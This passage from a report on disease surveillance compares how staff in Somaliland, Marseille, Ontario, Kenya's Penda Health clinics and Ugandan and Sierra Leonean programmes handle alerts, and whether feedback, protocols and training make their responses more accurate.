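However, knowing the results may not change behaviour. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment got immediate feedback and still followed much of the wrong advice. Accurate feedback, like accurate confidence figures, could lead staff to dismiss alerts worth checking, unless the sheet reported what happened after the real ones.

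Surveillance programmes offer little direct evidence on whether feedback affects staff's trust in alerts. Those in Somaliland, Marseille and Ontario kept some record of what staff did with alerts, but none compared staff who heard the results with staff who did not.

### Fast checks and missing results in Somaliland

Volunteers for the Somali Red Crescent text a code to a software platform called Nyss when they see one of four health problems in their village. The software applies fixed limits and uses no AI. It notifies a supervisor after one report of fever with rash, or after five reports of acute diarrhoea within seven days and 20 kilometres. The supervisor contacts the volunteer to check that the report fits the definition and is not a duplicate, then passes it to the health ministry. The programme uses "alert" only for reports that have passed this check.

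*Community-based surveillance programme evaluation using the platform Nyss* gives the figures for two regions in 2021.

| | Awdal | Togdheer |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications to supervisors | 138 | 218 |
| Checked within 12 hours | 75% | 93% |
| Alerts passed to the ministry | 115 | 213 |
| Alerts marked closed | 115 | 213 |
| Alerts with any outcome recorded | 72 | 136 |
| Alerts with "action taken" recorded | 61 | 133 |
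| Alerts the authorities dismissed | 10 | 2 |
| Alerts with a positive laboratory test recorded | 0 | 15 |

Alerts were checked quickly, but most of the results are missing. Supervisors closed every alert, which should have meant that someone had responded, yet 43 of the Awdal alerts have no recorded outcome. Only 53 percent have a recorded action, and none has a diagnosis. The 15 positive tests in Togdheer were recorded without the name of the disease.

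A record of "action taken" does not show whether an alert was real, because the action could be a referral to a clinic or a talk about hygiene. The evaluators treat it in one passage as a sign that someone had found a disease, but concede in another that it shows only that someone did something. The share of Togdheer's alerts that were real is 7 percent if only positive tests count, and 99 percent if every alert the authorities did not dismiss counts. A supervisor could not determine from these records how far to trust the volunteers' reports.

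The evaluators give several reasons for the gaps. The Red Crescent works in villages and has no access to the records of the clinics where sick people go. Laboratories are scarce, and the authorities sometimes do not declare outbreaks for political reasons. Supervisors were supposed to ask the ministry and the volunteer what had happened and log the answer, but the ministry did not always have one.

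Volunteers got an automatic reply to each report, with advice on first aid and prevention. The reply was sent too soon to include the outcome, but a second text two weeks later could include it. Some volunteers learned the outcome anyway. One told the interviewers that several reports of fever and rash had turned out to be measles and had brought help to the area. The evaluators recommend recording outcomes wherever the ministry can share them, and stressing this in supervisor training.

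### Weekly review in a Marseille laboratory

Staff at the laboratory that serves Marseille's four university hospitals review its surveillance alarms together. *Real-Time Microbiology Laboratory Surveillance System to Detect Abnormal Events and Emerging Infections* (Abat, Chaudet and colleagues, 2015) describes the laboratory's two Excel systems, neither of which uses AI. BALYSES counts the patients infected with each species of bacteria every week, and MARSS counts bacteria with each pattern of antibiotic resistance. Both raise an alarm when a count is more than two standard deviations above its historical average. MARSS also raises an alarm for any single sample with certain dangerous kinds of resistance.

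Epidemiologists and laboratory staff review the alarms once a week. If they think an alarm is sound, laboratory scientists and doctors investigate it immediately with the hospitals' infection-control team. Confirmed events can be reported to the regional health agency. Most of the people who learn the results therefore also judge the next week's alarms.

Abat and colleagues found that over 55 weeks, six of 21 BALYSES alarms (28 percent) and 16 of 31 MARSS alarms (52 percent) proved real. They also list the result of every investigation, so readers can separate the kinds of alarm.

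| Kind of alarm | Alarms | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MARSS: one sample that seemed to resist carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics | 17 | 15 |
| MARSS: an unusual number of samples with some resistance pattern | 14 | 1 |
| BALYSES: an unusual number of samples or patients with one species | 21 | 6 |

Someone who knew only that half of MARSS alarms were real would trust the carbapenem alarms too little and the others far too much. Staff who attended the meetings could have learned the difference within a few months. The comparison flatters the carbapenem alarms somewhat, because a laboratory test can quickly show whether one bacterium makes the enzyme that causes the resistance, while showing that several patients infected one another takes much longer. The one confirmed alarm in the middle row was a rise in resistant *E. coli* that nobody could explain. (The list also marks three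 unexplained BALYSES alarms as true, which the total of six leaves out.)

The meeting probably did much of the filtering too. BALYSES followed about 600 species, so if even 1 percent of the weekly counts had crossed the limit, it would have raised more than 300 alarms in 55 weeks. Abat and colleagues list only "validated" alarms, so the 21 are presumably those that remained after the first discussion. If so, the PPV of the raw alarms was much lower than 28 percent.

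Reviewing alarms together can also expose faults in the system. One alarm about resistant *Klebsiella* came from a technical problem in MARSS, which staff corrected immediately. National holidays had caused false alarms by shifting data collection dates.

Setting up the two systems cost about €13,800, mostly for four months of a doctoral student's time. A district would find the meeting harder to copy than the software, because the Marseille staff work for one institution and run the tests themselves, while a district officer would have to get clinics, the laboratory and the ministry on the same phone call. Abat and colleagues did not ask whether the meetings made staff trust the alarms more.

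### Standard protocols in Ontario

A response protocol tells staff which steps to take after an alert. Rivera, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, tested one with 15 local public health agencies in Ontario, Canada. The agencies were already monitoring emergency department visits for respiratory illness, a form of syndromic surveillance, which tracks symptoms before diagnosis.

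The nine supported agencies received a three-step protocol: look for data errors, check whether the cases cluster by person, place or time, and judge whether the alert matters for public health. They also received extra alerts from a new CUSUM-based rule. Their staff had helped to design the protocol and the rule, and had asked for a rule that favoured specificity over sensitivity. The six control agencies carried on as before.

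The researchers randomised the agencies crudely. They ranked them by population, labelled them alternately 0 and 1, and tossed a coin to decide which group would receive support. They then dropped one control agency that monitored only school absences, and tossed a coin again to assign an agency that joined late. This balanced the groups by size, but with so few agencies, differences in staffing or habits could easily have remained. Both agencies that used their own detection systems, for example, ended up in the control group.

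Staff logged what they did about 1,969 alerts between October 2013 and February 2015. Year 1 ended in August 2014.

| Share of alerts for which staff | Supported, year 1 | Control, year 1 | Supported, year 2 | Control, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked for data errors | 38% | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Checked for clustering | 62% | 97% | 77% | 77% |
| Made any response | 18% | 82% | 58% | 38% |
| Responded with "watchful waiting" | 4% | 66% | 46% | 20% |
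| Notified outside bodies, such as hospitals | 1% | 16% | 15% | 4% |

In the first year, supported agencies responded to far fewer alerts. In the second year, they responded to more in raw percentages, but these count every alert equally, so an agency with many alerts can dominate its group. After adjusting for that and for population size, Rivera and colleagues estimated lower odds of a response in supported agencies in year 2, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference or higher odds.

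Most of the gap in year 1 was in watchful waiting, which meant looking at the alert again the next day. Without watchful waiting, the groups did not differ significantly in either year. Rivera and colleagues had not originally counted it as a response, but added it because so many agencies reported it.

One suggested explanation is that supported agencies responded less to alerts because they were more discriminating, and therefore more efficient. Some evidence supports this. In year 1, supported staff looked for data errors about four times as often as control staff, so they may have explained away alerts that control staff kept watching. Neither group detected any outbreak through the alerts, so responding less had no known downside for the supported agencies.

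But the same figures could reflect a loss of vigilance. In year 1, supported staff were less likely to check for clustering, the step most likely to reveal an outbreak. If none of the alerts was real, careful and careless agencies could both have ignored nearly all of them without visible harm. To tell them apart, the researchers would need a list of respiratory outbreaks that the agencies had found in other ways, to check whether staff had dismissed an alert shortly before each one. The study reports no such list.

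The protocol may not have caused the change. The new rule's alerts reached agencies about a week late and made up only 11 percent of the total. A severe ice storm disrupted reporting in the first winter, and the second brought a bad influenza season with many more alerts. Staff also filled in the logs themselves and may have copied entries from one alert to the next. In interviews, they reported no change in their practice.

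The study's rough measure of trust is whether an agency considered this kind of data a primary source of information. In year 1, agencies that did were much more likely to respond to alerts, but not when watchful waiting was excluded from the responses. Trust in the data seems to have led staff to keep watching but not to do much more. Many said they waited for an alert to repeat before taking it seriously, a practice much like the wait-and-see rules described earlier.

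Small agencies with part-time surveillance staff and data from a single hospital struggled most. Rivera and colleagues contrast this with England, where a central team applies one protocol to every alert and passes on only those that meet set criteria. Local staff there have less to check, but they depend on the central team to tell them what it discarded.

### Coaching and better alerts at Penda Health

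The strongest evidence that an organisation can change how staff respond to alerts comes from a tool that advises clinicians, not from outbreak surveillance. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain, uses AI Consult, which is built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

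*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran unseen so the researchers could record the warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits (the two groups as listed add up to 39,579). OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees are co-authors.

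Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the month before, when they had the tool but little support, the reductions were 6 and 4 percent and could have been due to chance.

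Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, but they do not report what share of red warnings clinicians ignored. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended this way both among clinicians with the tool, who could see the warnings, and among those without it, so the warnings were changing very little. After Penda intervened, the share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

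Penda had found several reasons for the poor response and dealt with each differently.

| Problem | What Penda did |
|---|---|
| Warnings arrived too late to use | Rewrote the code, cutting the average wait to under three seconds |
| Warnings asked for details clinicians did not usually record, or tests the clinics did not have | Changed the model's instructions |
| Clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy | Coached them to write during the visit |
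| Clinicians saw little value in the warnings | Had colleagues present real cases in which a red warning had improved care |
| Clinicians did not know how they compared with others | Sent each one their rate of unresolved red warnings and their rank |

These changes overlapped, so the study cannot show which worked. Some of the early "ignoring" happened because red warnings were not reliably visible, not because staff distrusted the tool. An infant with low oxygen died in those weeks after the tool had produced several red warnings, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

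Penda's feedback also differed from outcome feedback in that it showed clinicians how often they had left a warning unresolved, not how often the warnings were right. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21 percent of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but reviewers saw no diagnostic error in more than half of the unresolved red cases, so clinicians may have had good reason to leave some of those warnings alone.

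By the end, the most responsive tenth of clinicians were leaving no visits with unresolved red warnings. Either their warnings were unusually accurate or they were following some wrong ones, and a ranking based on unresolved warnings rewards both. The least responsive clinicians became even less responsive towards the end, so the ranking did not motivate everyone. In outbreak work, where most alerts are false, ranking officers by unchecked alerts might be useful, but ranking them by alerts they declined to escalate would push them to pass on alerts they would otherwise have correctly dismissed. The targets for Ebola alerts in Mambasa created similar pressure.

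Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent in the group that could see the warnings and stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group. The clinicians who saw the warnings may have improved at treating patients or at writing notes that did not trigger red responses. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so they could not fully tell which had happened.

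A later randomised trial at Penda involved nearly 10,000 patient visits. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that independent Kenyan doctors judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, but that treatment failures did not differ significantly. One researcher said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. According to the medical news service epocrates, experts judged more than 90 percent of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. This makes it more likely that clinicians who followed nearly every red warning were right to do so, though appropriate advice does not always correct an error.

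A health ministry could copy Penda's unseen mode by running a new alert rule in the background for a few months, having a small team check the alerts, and fixing the obvious faults before any officer has a reason to distrust the rule.

### Training people to raise better alerts

Where alerts start with a person's report, training can make them more accurate. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7‑1‑7 bottleneck insights* (2025) describes a programme in which mentors visit health facilities every month to teach staff to recognise and report dangerous diseases. The name refers to a target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to complete the early response. After 19 Ugandan districts joined, they produced 57 percent of the country's alerts, despite being only 14 percent of its districts. The Alliance reports that they also generated fewer false alarms.

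This claim is promising, but little evidence supports it. The figures imply that a mentored district raised about eight times as many alerts as an average district elsewhere, but the Alliance does not give the earlier numbers, and the programme may have chosen districts that already reported a lot. The Alliance also gives no count of false alarms, so "fewer" could mean a smaller share of alerts or a smaller number, which would be remarkable with so many more alerts. The Alliance promotes the approach, and the account has no comparison group for Uganda.

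A comparison of mpox cases in Sierra Leone found a more modest difference. Mentored facilities detected 83 percent of cases within seven days, compared with 79 percent at other facilities. The Alliance reports significant differences in safety measures and readiness for more patients, but not in speed.

Training can also give people too much to remember. The volunteers who watched for Ebola in Sierra Leonean villages in 2015 learned six triggers for a report, such as two people in one household falling ill within a week. For *Community Event-Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone*, Stone, Miller and colleagues (2016) interviewed 50 of the roughly 7,000 volunteers. The 50 recalled an average of three triggers. Seventy percent remembered the trigger about sick travellers, but only 28 percent remembered the arguably most important one, illness or death in someone who had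 been in contact with a suspected Ebola patient. The 50 were not a random sample, so the average for all the volunteers could be different.

Of the 9,131 alerts volunteers sent between March and August, 94 percent matched none of the six triggers, and most of those were reports of deaths. Forgetfulness explains only part of this, because the health ministry required people to report every death, whatever the cause, and many volunteers saw that as their job.

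Stone and colleagues suggest that six triggers may be too many and too abstract. The Somali Red Crescent's four simpler definitions seem to have caused fewer problems, since supervisors judged that 89 percent of the signals they checked in Awdal and 99 percent in Togdheer fitted a definition. As in Yemen, however, a report could fit a definition without being real, and the definitions were very broad.

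The Sierra Leonean volunteers also had little chance to practise, because the network started so late that few of them saw the events they had learned to look for. Drills can supply some of that practice. The 7-1-7 Alliance describes 58 exercises with simulated patients, in which 71 percent of facilities reached the correct diagnosis. Participants can learn the right answer the same day, which officers checking real alerts often cannot. But nearly every drill contains an outbreak, so staff learn to recognise measles but not how rarely a measles alert is true.
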